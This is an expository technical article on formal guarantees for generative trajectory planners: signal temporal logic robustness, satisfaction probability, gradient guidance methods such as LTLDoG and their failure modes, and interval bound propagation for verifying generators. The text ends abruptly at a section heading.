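# Formal guarantees for steering generative planners toward outputs that satisfy a specification

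## Generative planners, specifications and kinds of guarantee

A generative planner is a generative model that produces trajectories, which are sequences of states for a robot or vehicle to follow. Like an image generator, it turns random numbers into an output that resembles its training data, such as a collection of routes through a maze. Different random numbers give different routes. This variety is useful because there is often more than one good way around an obstacle, but some generated routes break rules that every training route obeyed.

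A generative planner can violate a specification frequently, even when all its training examples satisfy it. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on routes through a U-shaped maze, none of which hit a wall. They then had to draw roughly 2,500 samples to collect 200 that met the maze's safety rule. They attribute the failures to the model generalising from its examples without any explicit information about the regions to avoid.

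Researchers have proposed several ways to make generative planners meet a specification, meaning a precise condition that a trajectory either satisfies or violates. Most of these methods leave the trained model unchanged and alter how it produces samples. Their guarantees range from none to a proof that no output of the modified planner violates the specification.

### From noise to a trajectory

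The simplest generator to analyse belongs to the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Training involves two neural networks. The generator $G$ takes a random vector $z$ and outputs an artificial example. The discriminator $D$ takes an example and outputs an estimate of the probability that it came from the real data. The two networks pull a single objective in opposite directions:

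$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for functions of unlimited capacity, this game reaches its optimum exactly when the generator's output distribution equals the data distribution. A real network only approximates this optimum, and the objective contains no term for walls or goals.

After training, only the generator is used. Sampling means drawing one latent input $z$, usually from a standard normal distribution, and running it through the network once. A planner's output is a list of coordinates, so a route of 24 states in the plane is 48 numbers. Giacomarra and colleagues also feed their generator the starting position. With that position fixed, $z$ alone determines the trajectory, so all the randomness comes from this one vector, whose dimension the designer chooses.

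Diffusion models spread the work over many steps. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) described in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM), a fixed procedure first ruins the training data by adding Gaussian noise in $K$ small steps of variance $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$. With $\bar\alpha_k = \prod_{i \le k}(1-\beta_i)$, the example after $k$ steps is

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

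Ho and colleagues used $K = 1000$ steps, with $\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves less than 1% of the original amplitude at the end. They then trained a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)$ to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy example, by minimising the squared error. To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_K$ and works backwards:

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{\beta_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\right) + \sigma_k w_k .$$

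The expression in brackets removes a little of the estimated noise. The last term adds new noise through $w_k$, a standard normal vector drawn afresh at every step except the final one, where it is zero.

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, applied this method to planning with a model they named Diffuser. Here $x_k$ is a whole noisy plan, an array with one column of state and action for each moment $t$ along the route, and each denoising step $k$ revises every column at once. Janner and colleagues chose this over generating the route from start to finish because, when the plan must end at a given goal, a good next state depends on the future as well as the past. To make the plan begin where the robot is, they overwrite its first state with the robot's current state after every denoising step. The robot executes the first action,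 and the planner then starts over.

The fresh noise complicates proofs about the output. A DDPM trajectory depends on the starting noise and on $K-1$ further random vectors, so the starting noise alone does not determine the route. One could recover a deterministic map by stacking all these vectors into a single latent input, but that input would be $K$ times as long as the starting noise. For a planar route of 17 states and only six denoising steps, it would contain 204 random numbers instead of 34.

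Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) found a cheaper way out in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM). They observed that the training objective depends only on how noisy an example is at each level, and not on the path by which the noise arrived. One trained network therefore serves a whole family of samplers:

$$x_{k-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{k-1}-\sigma_k^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k) + \sigma_k w_k, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}} .$$

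Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the clean trajectory. The sampler moves to that estimate and then adds back noise at the next lower level, mostly along the direction the network has just estimated. One particular value of $\sigma_k$ gives the DDPM sampler. Setting $\sigma_k = 0$ at every step removes the random term, so the final trajectory is a fixed function of $x_K$, just as a GAN's output is a fixed function of $z$. This determinism is the sampler's main advantage for verification. Song and colleagues developed the sampler for speed. It can skip noise levels, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than a DDPM.

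DDIM and DDPM samplers built on the same network do not in general produce the same distribution of trajectories, so a proof about the DDIM sampler does not carry over to the DDPM. Giacomarra and colleagues trained a diffusion planner as a DDPM and then ran it as a DDIM to make verification feasible. They report that removing the intermediate noise sharply reduced the variance of the samples.

Flow matching is a close relative that is deterministic from the outset. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, train a network $v_t(x)$ to output a velocity, the direction and speed at which a point should move at time $t$. In the simplest version, training pairs a noise vector $x_0$ with a data example $x_1$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and asks the network to match the displacement $x_1 - x_0$ (up to a small smoothing constant). Generation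 solves the ordinary differential equation

$$\frac{d}{dt}\phi_t(x) = v_t(\phi_t(x)), \qquad \phi_0(x) = x,$$

from $t=0$ to $t=1$. In practice a computer takes a finite number of short straight steps, the Euler method, which is the solver that *Value Flows* (2025) uses. The kinship with diffusion is close: Lipman and colleagues recover the usual diffusion paths as special cases, and Song and colleagues showed that a DDIM update is itself similar to an Euler step on a differential equation.

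A flow, as *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) defines it, is also a bijection. Every output comes from exactly one input, so the latent vector must be as long as the trajectory. DDIM has the same length requirement but a GAN does not, and this difference affects how much computation verification takes.

### Stating the rule

A computer cannot check an instruction like "drive safely". In their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out that reward functions and demonstrations, the usual ways of telling a learned system what to do, cannot concisely define tasks that unfold over time. Most work on planners instead uses signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on real-valued signals over time, which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. In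 a later paper, they give a typical requirement from circuit design: a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300.

The building blocks are predicates $\mu$ of the form $g(s_t) > 0$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $g$ is any real-valued function, such as the distance to a wall minus one metre. The grammar for combining them is short:

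$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \;\mid\; \mu \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\, \mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2 .$$

Negation and conjunction have their ordinary meaning. The "until" formula $\varphi_1\, \mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$ holds at time $t$ if $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment $t'$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment from $t$ up to $t'$. Planning formulas mostly use two abbreviations. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi$, stands for $\mathrm{true}\; \mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\, \varphi$ and means that $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the interval. "Always $\varphi$", written $\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds throughout the interval. For example, the formula in the road-intersection task of Giacomarra and colleagues requires the car always to stay clear of the four road corners and eventually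 to settle in the lane that a left turn leads to.

These rules determine whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, but not by how much it passes or fails. The robustness value $\rho$ measures that margin. For a predicate, the robustness is $g(s_t)$. Negation flips the sign, and conjunction takes the smaller of the two values. "Always" takes the minimum over the interval and "eventually" the maximum, as Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) set out in their tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it does not. Conventions differ at zero. Tumova and colleagues count $g = 0$ as satisfying a predicate, while Giacomarra and colleagues require $g > 0$.

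As an example, take the rule "always stay at least 1 m from the wall and eventually reach the goal". Let the wall run along the horizontal axis, so that a point's height is its distance from the wall, and let the goal be a disc of radius 0.5 m around the point (4, 2). A planner proposes five positions, in metres:

| Time | Position | Distance to wall minus 1 | 0.5 minus distance to goal centre |
|---|---|---|---|
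| 0 | (0, 2.0) | 1.0 | −3.50 |
| 1 | (1, 1.6) | 0.6 | −2.53 |
| 2 | (2, 1.3) | 0.3 | −1.62 |
| 3 | (3, 1.7) | 0.7 | −0.54 |
| 4 | (4, 2.1) | 1.1 | 0.40 |

The "always" part takes the minimum of the wall column, 0.3, and the "eventually" part takes the maximum of the goal column, 0.4. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the trajectory satisfies the rule with robustness 0.3, which is set by the position at time 2. If that position had been 0.9 m from the wall, the robustness would have been −0.1, however well the rest of the route went. If the route had stopped at time 3, the robustness would have been −0.54.

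*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restates an earlier result that if a trajectory has robustness $r$, no disturbance that changes every predicate's value by less than $r$ can alter the verdict. Moving a point by some distance changes its distance to the wall or to the goal centre by no more than that, so here all five positions could shift by anything under 30 cm and the rule would still hold. Robustness can be read as a distance in this way only if the predicates are in metres, because doubling $g$ doubles the robustness without making the trajectory any safer.

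Donzé and Maler note that this spatial robustness does not measure how close a signal comes to missing a deadline. If the robot on the five-point route runs one step late, it is still at (3, 1.7) when the deadline arrives and violates the rule, despite the margin of 0.3. They define a separate time robustness to measure this, but work on generative planners mostly uses the spatial version.

### Satisfaction probability

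With a deterministic generator and a formula in hand, one can ask how likely the planner is to comply. Giacomarra and colleagues define the satisfaction probability as the chance that a random latent input leads to a satisfying trajectory. Write $\bar{B}$ for the satisfying set, the set of all latent inputs whose outputs meet the specification, and $p$ for the latent density. Then

$$P(\varphi) = \Pr_{z \sim p}\big[\,G(z) \text{ satisfies } \varphi\,\big] = \int_{\bar{B}} p(z)\, dz .$$

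The probability that a generated trajectory meets the specification is the probability that the planner's latent variable falls in the satisfying set, the region of latent values that produce compliant trajectories. Suppose a toy planner draws a single latent number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and produces routes whose closest approach to the wall is $2.25 + 0.5z$ metres. If routes must stay at least 1 m from the wall, the satisfying set is $z \ge -2.5$. Its probability mass is 0.9938, so about one route in 160 comes too close.

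For a real planner, nobody can write down the satisfying set, because it is an irregular region in a space of dozens of dimensions and $G$ is a neural network. One can sometimes prove that a smaller region lies inside the set by bounding the network's outputs over a whole box of inputs.

An unmodified planner can be expected to satisfy its specification with probability below one, even after excellent training. Suppose an obstacle has good routes on both sides, and the start and destination are fixed. Because the networks are continuous, moving $z$ gradually from an input that gives a left-hand route to one that gives a right-hand route also moves the path gradually, so at some point the path must cross the obstacle (counting the line between successive states as part of the path). Nearby inputs also give colliding paths, so collisions have positive probability. This holds for GANs, DDIM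 samplers and flows. The problem is worse for an exactly solved flow with Gaussian noise. Such a flow has positive density at every point of the output space, by the change-of-variables formula that Lipman and colleagues use, so it has a positive probability of breaking any rule whose violations fill some volume. A method that aims for probability one must therefore change either the distribution of $z$ or the map from $z$ to a trajectory.

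### Four claims that are easy to confuse

On the U-shaped maze, Giacomarra and colleagues report that their GAN planner scores 1.00 both under ordinary gradient guidance, which searches for latent inputs with high robustness, and under their own certified method. The score is 200 divided by the number of samples needed to obtain 200 satisfying ones, so a score that rounds to 1.00 allows at most one failure. The certified method's result is also supported by a proof, but this count is the only evidence for gradient guidance, which scored only 0.72 on the road intersection.

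An observed success rate describes only the samples tested. The toy planner above violates its rule in one of every 160 routes on average, yet it has about a 29% chance of passing a test of 200 samples without a failure. Deliberately searching for violations, known as falsification, usually finds faults better than random testing does. But Manganaris and colleagues class it as weaker than verification, because failing to find a violation does not show that none exists.

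Statistics can turn a test into a bound that holds with stated confidence. Suppose a tester decides in advance to draw 200 independent samples, and all of them comply. If the true violation probability were $q$, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{200}$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 1.5%. The tester can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the planner violates its rule at most 1.5% of the time. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for calibrating predictions on held-out data, yields similar statements. A large practical advantage of such bounds is that they don't require access to the inside of the model. However, they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test, and stricter bounds require more samples. A bound of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million samples, all of them compliant.

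Satisfaction with probability one means $P(\varphi) = 1$, which no number of samples can establish. In the toy case, removing every $z$ below −2.5 from the normal distribution and renormalizing the rest makes the violation probability exactly zero. The proof relies on knowing the formula for the clearance, and it applies only to this truncated distribution, so anyone who later draws $z$ in some other way has to redo it.

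A still stronger guarantee, which does not involve probability, is that $G(z)$ satisfies $\varphi$ for every $z$ in a set $S$. If the sampler draws only from $S$, this implies satisfaction with probability one. The converse fails because violations can occur on a set of probability zero. For example, if $z$ is standard normal, the robustness is $|z|$ and the rule requires a value above zero, the planner complies with probability one but violates the rule at $z = 0$.

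For most planners, the gap between satisfying the specification with probability one and satisfying it for every input is narrow. If the generator and the predicates are continuous and the latent density is positive throughout a box, then any input in the box with negative robustness has neighbours with negative robustness too, and together these inputs have positive probability. So if satisfaction has probability one on the box, the only possible exceptions are inputs with a robustness of exactly zero. This argument depends on continuity, which a planner that switches abruptly between modes may lack.

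The more practical difference appears when somebody changes the sampler. A claim about every input in $S$ holds under any reweighting of $S$, but a probability-one claim can fail because it allows violations on a set of probability zero, to which the new distribution can give positive probability. Neither claim implies that $S$ is large. A proof can be valid for a box with only a millionth of the latent probability, and restricting the planner to that box can make it repeat nearly the same route each time. Giacomarra and colleagues state their goal as satisfaction with probability one, but their verifier checks the stronger condition of compliance at every latent input in a box.

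## Gradient guidance with temporal logic

### Why safe training data are not enough

A continuous generator that produces routes on both sides of an obstacle will inevitably produce some that collide with it. For example, let the output be the point at which a vehicle passes the obstacle, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and let the training data contain only −1 and 1, equally often. The generator is $G(z) = 5z$, clipped to $[-1, 1]$, with $z$ standard normal. Any output below 0.5 in absolute value is a collision, which happens when $|z| < 0.1$, or about 8% of the time.

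Collisions then occur when $|z| < 0.1$, which has a probability of about 8%. A steeper generator crosses from one side to the other over a narrower range of inputs. A slope of 50 shrinks the range to $|z| < 0.01$ and the probability to about 0.8%. In general, the probability is roughly 0.4 divided by the slope, so a collision rate of one in a million needs a slope of 400,000, and no finite slope brings the rate to zero.

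*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) made this point about GANs, and *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that a continuous generator puts positive probability outside a disconnected target, whatever the training algorithm. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, put a number on it. Suppose the data lie on two equally likely pieces a distance $D$ apart, and the generator has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Two latent inputs whose outputs land on different pieces must then lie at least $D/L$ apart, so there is a gap between them in latent space. Under a normal distribution this gap has the least probability when it is a flat slab. If the generator samples both pieces equally, the share $\bar\alpha$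 of its outputs that land on the data must satisfy

$$\bar\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\bar\alpha/2)^2\right) \le 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the example, the safe outputs form two pieces a distance 1 apart. For a slope of 5 the theorem puts the collision rate at 7.94% or more, and the actual rate is 7.97%, so the toy generator does almost as well as any generator of that slope could.

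The condition about sampling both pieces equally is important because a generator that produces routes on only one side of the obstacle can satisfy the specification every time and still lose half its routes.

Diffusion models are less exposed to this problem. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues proved a similar bound for one-pass generators in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022). They noted that common methods for stabilising training keep the Lipschitz constant small, which makes the bound more restrictive. Diffusion models did not suffer from this limit in their experiments, probably because a diffusion sampler applies its network many times and the slopes of the steps multiply. The violation rate of a DDIM sampler can therefore be tiny, though not zero. In practice it is not always tiny. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode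 Interpolation* (2024) reports that diffusion models frequently generate samples between nearby clusters of data, though far fewer between distant ones.

These theorems give a minimum failure rate, and the actual rate can be higher. A U-shaped maze has only one way round, so a planner need not cross a wall there, but the GAN planner of Giacomarra and colleagues usually did.

### Following the robustness gradient

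Gradient guidance exploits the fact that a robustness value, unlike a yes-or-no verdict, has a slope. If the planner's output violates the formula, the derivative of the robustness shows which small change would reduce the violation. *Greed is Good* (2025) sorts the methods into two families. End-to-end guidance runs the whole sampler, computes the robustness of the finished trajectory and carries the derivative back to the latent input:

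$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z\, \rho(G(z)).$$

In the toy example, $\rho = |G(z)| - 0.5$. The input $z = 0.05$ gives an output of 0.25 and a robustness of −0.25. The derivative of $\rho$ with respect to $z$ is 5, so one gradient step with $\eta = 0.02$ moves the input to 0.15, where the output is 0.75 and the robustness is 0.25.

With a GAN, each such step costs one pass forward and one back. With a diffusion model, the derivative has to travel back through every denoising step. Posterior guidance avoids this cost by nudging the unfinished plan during sampling. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, were early to do this with STL. Their model generates accelerations and turning rates for a simulated car, and a simple vehicle model converts these into positions, so every plan is drivable as far as that vehicle model is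 accurate. At each of 100 denoising steps, they take several gradient steps on the robustness of the predicted plan and cap the total change at the variance $\beta_k$ of that step's noise. They present the result as a trade-off between obeying the rule and resembling real traffic, since a rule such as driving far below the speed limit is itself unrealistic. (A bounded nudge also cannot enforce a rule with probability one, a limit that exact conditioning makes precise.)

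The robustness itself needs some repair before anyone can differentiate it usefully. Because it is built from minima and maxima, its gradient usually depends on a single state, such as the position at time 2 in the earlier five-position route. Most planners therefore replace each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation, and the approximation can get the verdict wrong. A common choice replaces the maximum of $m$ values by

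$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\beta v_i},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by up to $(\log m)/\beta$. Suppose a robot waits for 64 time steps just 0.1 m outside its goal. The robustness of "eventually reach the goal" is −0.1, but with $\beta = 10$ the smooth version is about +0.32, and a solver that trusts it would accept the plan.

Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) observed this failure in trajectory optimisation in *SparseMax-∂STL*, where a solver constrained by the log-sum-exp robustness returned a violating trajectory for a simulated wheeled robot. Subtracting the largest possible excess makes the approximation a sound bound, but the gradient then spreads over a growing number of irrelevant time steps as plans get longer. On a robot-arm task, the violating states' share of the gradient dropped from 0.22 to 0.04 as the horizon grew from 10 to 80 seconds. The paper proposes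 a different approximation that never exceeds the true robustness and kept this share at 1. Its soundness does not extend to the motion between sampled time steps.

Smoothing can also make the connectedness argument apply to the guided planner. In the toy example, the exact robustness has a kink at $z = 0$, and the gradient pushes inputs on either side of it apart. A single step with $\eta = 0.02$ brings every input except zero to safety. If the generator and the softened robustness are both smooth, however, a fixed number of gradient steps is a continuous function of the starting input. The guided planner is then another continuous generator, so if it still produces routes on both sides of the obstacle, it still collides with positive probability. Guidance can make the crossing between the two sides much steeper, which makes that probability correspondingly small.

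### LTLDoG

Feng, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *LTLDoG*, built the best-known planner of this kind. They write specifications in linear temporal logic over finite sequences. It has the same "always", "eventually" and "until" as STL, but its basic statements are simply true or false at each step and its operators carry no time limits. The aim is to sample from the trained diffusion model conditioned on the formula $\varphi$ being true. By Bayes' rule, the direction in which to move a noisy plan $x_k$ is

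$$\nabla_{x_k} \log p(x_k \mid \varphi) = \nabla_{x_k} \log p(x_k) + \nabla_{x_k} \log p(\varphi \mid x_k).$$

The trained network already supplies the first term. The second involves the probability that $x_k$, once fully denoised, will satisfy the formula. Computing it means averaging over every clean trajectory that $x_k$ could turn into, which is impractical, so Feng and colleagues make two substitutions. They replace the average with a single trajectory, the network's current estimate $\hat{x}_0$, and they replace the yes-or-no verdict with a softened robustness value $f$, taking the likelihood to be proportional to $e^{f}$. Each denoising step then ends with the nudge

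$$x_{k-1} \leftarrow x_{k-1} + \zeta_k\, \nabla_{x_k} f(\varphi, \hat{x}_0).$$

The second substitution changes the target distribution. A plan that goes 0.1 into a forbidden region has $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%, of the weight of a plan that clears it by 0.1. Even a perfect sampler would therefore return some plans that violate the specification.

This version, LTLDoG-S, needs a differentiable expression for quantities such as the distance to a region. LTLDoG-R instead trains a network to predict the satisfaction value from a noisy trajectory and an encoding of the temporal logic formula, then follows that network's gradient.

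Feng and colleagues compared both methods with plain Diffuser and SafeDiffuser on Maze2d, a simulated navigation benchmark. SafeDiffuser imposes barrier conditions during denoising and cannot handle temporal instructions. One task was to avoid three blocks. Another used randomly generated "until" formulas over six regions, such as avoiding one region until the robot has visited another. The table gives the percentage of trials that satisfied the specification, both as planned and after a controller had driven the route. LTLDoG-R was not trained on the formulas in the last two columns.

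| Method | Avoidance, planned | Avoidance, driven | New formulas in large maze, planned | New formulas in large maze, driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| SafeDiffuser | 99.4 | 12.3 | – | – |
| LTLDoG-S | 99.0 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| LTLDoG-R | 98.8 | 92.0 | 57.5 | 39.0 |

Guidance raises the share of plans that comply on the avoidance task from about one in ten to nearly all, but much of this gain disappears when a controller executes the plans. Part of the loss comes from the controller itself. When Feng and colleagues switched to one that visits every waypoint exactly, compliance during execution on the same task rose to 90.6% for LTLDoG-S and 99.6% for LTLDoG-R, but the reward for reaching the goal fell from 97 to 36 for LTLDoG-S and from 127 to 76 for LTLDoG-R.

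In PushT, where a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into position while avoiding certain regions, both versions of LTLDoG raised compliance from 34.8% to 85.6%. On temporal formulas outside the training set, compliance was 43% with LTLDoG-S and 66% with LTLDoG-R, compared with 31% without guidance.

Feng and colleagues also ran LTLDoG-S on a real four-legged robot. It satisfied its formulas in 92% of trials in a mock apartment and 96% in an office, while Diffuser satisfied none. These figures overstate the planner's reliability, because the team first selected feasible trajectories for the robot to execute. In simulation, about 86% of all the trajectories the planner generated for these rooms satisfied the formulas.

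### Later planners

One response to these mixed results was to train the planner with the formula as an input. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) does this with a flow-matching planner trained on 200,000 STL specifications, each paired with two trajectories that satisfy it. A graph neural network encodes the formula as a tree, with one node for each operator and each region. Planning requires no gradient steps, which makes the method fast. On a simulated robot arm, a version with 10 integration steps was about 124 times faster than direct gradient-based trajectory optimisation and satisfied more formulas.

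Meng and Fan also reimplemented LTLDoG and the traffic planner of Zhong and colleagues on a flow-matching base, and they report that their own planners beat both. The margin was small in the two maze environments, where the layout already restricts the routes.

The planner performed much worse on new formulas than on those used in training. For a simulated car with limited steering, it satisfied 97% of training formulas but only 45% of new ones. Meng and Fan draw 1,024 trajectories for each formula and count a success if at least one complies, so all 1,024 failed for 55% of the new formulas. If the draws are independent, the probability that a single trajectory satisfies such a formula is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Meng and Fan say that the method offers no soundness guarantee.

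Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) return to guidance in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* and apply it to teams of up to 128 simulated cars. They train a diffusion model on the routes of a single car and couple the cars only during sampling. The guidance combines each car's STL robustness with a penalty for plans that the cars' collision-avoiding controller could not track. They report that earlier STL-guided planners reached only 50–80% success, so they add a final check in which the planner draws eight candidate plans, computes their exact robustness and keeps the best. It redraws the plans of cars that still fail, up to 40 times.

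With 32 cars, the planner succeeded in at least 84% of runs, meaning that every car satisfied its formula and none collided. Most of its failures were collisions during execution, and few came from plans that violated their formulas. A gradient planner with no diffusion model never exceeded 20% success, and a version of the planner that guided each car separately averaged less than 79%.

The final check probably accounts for much of that last result, because it tests the true formula, while the gradient follows only an approximation. In theory, an accepted plan is certain to satisfy its formula. However, when the attempts run out, the planner returns the best plan it has found, even if that plan violates the formula.

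*Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) extends guidance to planners that output only actions. It uses a second network to predict the states that the actions would lead to, and differentiates the robustness through that network. On a task in which a robot arm must carry a can without tilting it more than 5 degrees, violations fell from 84% to 4%, and every run still completed the task. Choosing the best of several unguided samples only reduced violations to 82%, so the improvement here came from the gradient. However, the 4% represents two of 50 runs, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of 12% at the 95% level. Zoellner and colleagues name long-horizon formulas as the main unsolved problem.

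### How guidance fails

Gradient ascent stops wherever no small change raises the robustness, even if the formula is still false. Suppose the toy vehicle must pass on the right, so that the robustness is $G(z) - 0.5$. For every $z$ below −0.2, the output is −1 and the derivative is zero, so guidance never moves these inputs, which make up 42% of the distribution. Restarting from fresh inputs helps, since ten independent attempts all fail only about twice in 10,000 cases. For a real planner, though, nobody knows what fraction of inputs guidance cannot move.

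Guidance can get stuck in a similar way when a formula offers a choice, because the gradient points toward whichever option is currently closest to being satisfied, even if a wall blocks the way to it. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) addresses this by breaking the formula into parts and explicitly selecting among its alternatives.

In a second kind of failure, the plan satisfies the formula but no vehicle could follow it. If a route runs straight through the centre of a round obstacle, the quickest way out for each position inside is directly away from the centre, which here means forwards or backwards along the route. The gradient therefore pushes the positions apart until every listed state is safe but the route jumps from one side of the obstacle to the other. The diffusion model's denoising counteracts such jumps, because no training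 route contains one, but strong guidance can outweigh it. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) calls this "manifold rupture", where the manifold is the thin region of trajectory space that contains realistic routes. Feng and colleagues show an infeasible trajectory from LTLDoG-S and suspect the same cause, which would also help explain why so many of its compliant plans failed when driven.

Work on image generation suggests that the damage is hard to undo. According to *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026), samples that leave the realistic region in the early guided steps cannot return to it. The paper also predicts that networks trained to estimate noise, the usual kind, fail at lower guidance strengths than networks trained to estimate the clean sample.

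Guidance can also go wrong because it evaluates unfinished plans. In the toy data, every clean value is −1 or 1. A noisy value of 0 could turn into either, and both are safe, so the exact guidance term is zero. But the network's best estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of the two, 0, which is a head-on collision. LTLDoG-S would compute its gradient from this estimate, even though the model is trained to produce only −1 or 1.

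A network trained to score noisy plans, as in LTLDoG-R, avoids this error but introduces another. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that training with squared error teaches the network the average $\mathbb{E}[J(x_0) \mid x_k]$, where $J$ is the quantity to maximise. Exact guidance towards a distribution weighted by $e^{J}$ needs $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J(x_0)} \mid x_k]$ instead. The two can rank plans in opposite orders. Suppose half the possible outcomes of noisy plan A have robustness 1 and half have −9, while all the outcomes of plan B have −3. The averages are −4 and −3, so the learned guide ranks B higher, even though B always violates the formula. The exact values are about 0.3 and −3, which rank A higher.

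Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy trajectories the resulting error in the gradient grows at least as fast as the square root of the trajectory's dimension, so long plans are especially vulnerable. To address this, they project the plan onto a flat approximation of nearby training trajectories after each guided step. This keeps the plan realistic but doesn't check whether it satisfies the formula.

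Finally, the formula may be impossible to satisfy. In the LTLDoG experiments, the placement of walls and regions made some of the random formulas impossible to satisfy, which lowered the measured success rates. Guidance cannot detect this. When it ends with a negative robustness, the user cannot tell whether no compliant trajectory exists, whether one exists but the model cannot generate it, or whether the search got stuck. Every formula in Meng and Fan's data had known solutions, and the planner still failed to satisfy more than half of the new formulas for the simulated car.

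## Bounding what a generator can output

A neural network verifier can check a whole box of latent inputs at once, whereas gradient guidance tests inputs one at a time and so can never cover the infinitely many in the box. Starting from the box, the verifier computes for each layer a set that is certain to contain everything the layer can output. If every point in the final set meets the specification, so does every output the network can produce from the box. The computed sets are often larger than the true ones, which keeps the proof sound but means the verifier may fail to prove a specification that holds.

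For a planner, the final quantity can be a single number, the STL robustness of the trajectory. Robustness consists of minima and maxima, which can be written with $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) = \max(y, 0)$, the most common activation function in neural networks. For example, $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. The robustness calculation can therefore be added to the generator as a few extra layers. The verifier must then compute a sound lower bound on the robustness over the box. If that bound is above zero, every trajectory from the box satisfies the formula.

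### Interval propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its input intervals have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $\rho$, its output intervals have midpoints $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|\rho$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output.

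Take a generator with one latent input and two neurons,

$$G(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1),$$

and the specification $G(z) \ge 1.4$. The output is 0 up to $z=-1$, rises to 2 at $z=1$ and stays there, so the satisfying set is $z \ge 0.4$. A verifier does not know this. Suppose someone asks it about the interval from $1-r$ to $1+r$, with $r$ at most 2.

The first neuron receives values between $2-r$ and $2+r$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second receives values between $-r$ and $r$, which the ReLU maps to values between 0 and $r$. Interval propagation therefore gives a lower bound of $(2-r) - r = 2 - 2r$ on the difference. This bound is at least 1.4 as long as $r \le 0.3$, which certifies the interval from 0.7 to 1.3.

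The true minimum over the interval is $2-r$. Interval propagation gives a lower bound that is $r$ below this minimum. It pairs the lowest value of the first neuron, at $z = 1-r$, with the highest value of the second, at $z = 1+r$, even though no single input produces both.

This kind of loss grows quickly in a diffusion planner, where each denoising step subtracts from the noisy plan an estimate computed from that same plan. Suppose a step computes $x - 0.5x$, with the second term coming from the network. The step halves the range of $x$, but interval propagation treats the two terms as unrelated and multiplies the range by 1.5. After six such steps, the computed range is 729 times as wide as the true range.

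The looseness also depends on how the network was trained. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that interval bounds can be quite weak on general networks but become tight when the training objective includes them. This is of little use to someone who wants to certify a planner without retraining it.

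### Linear relaxation
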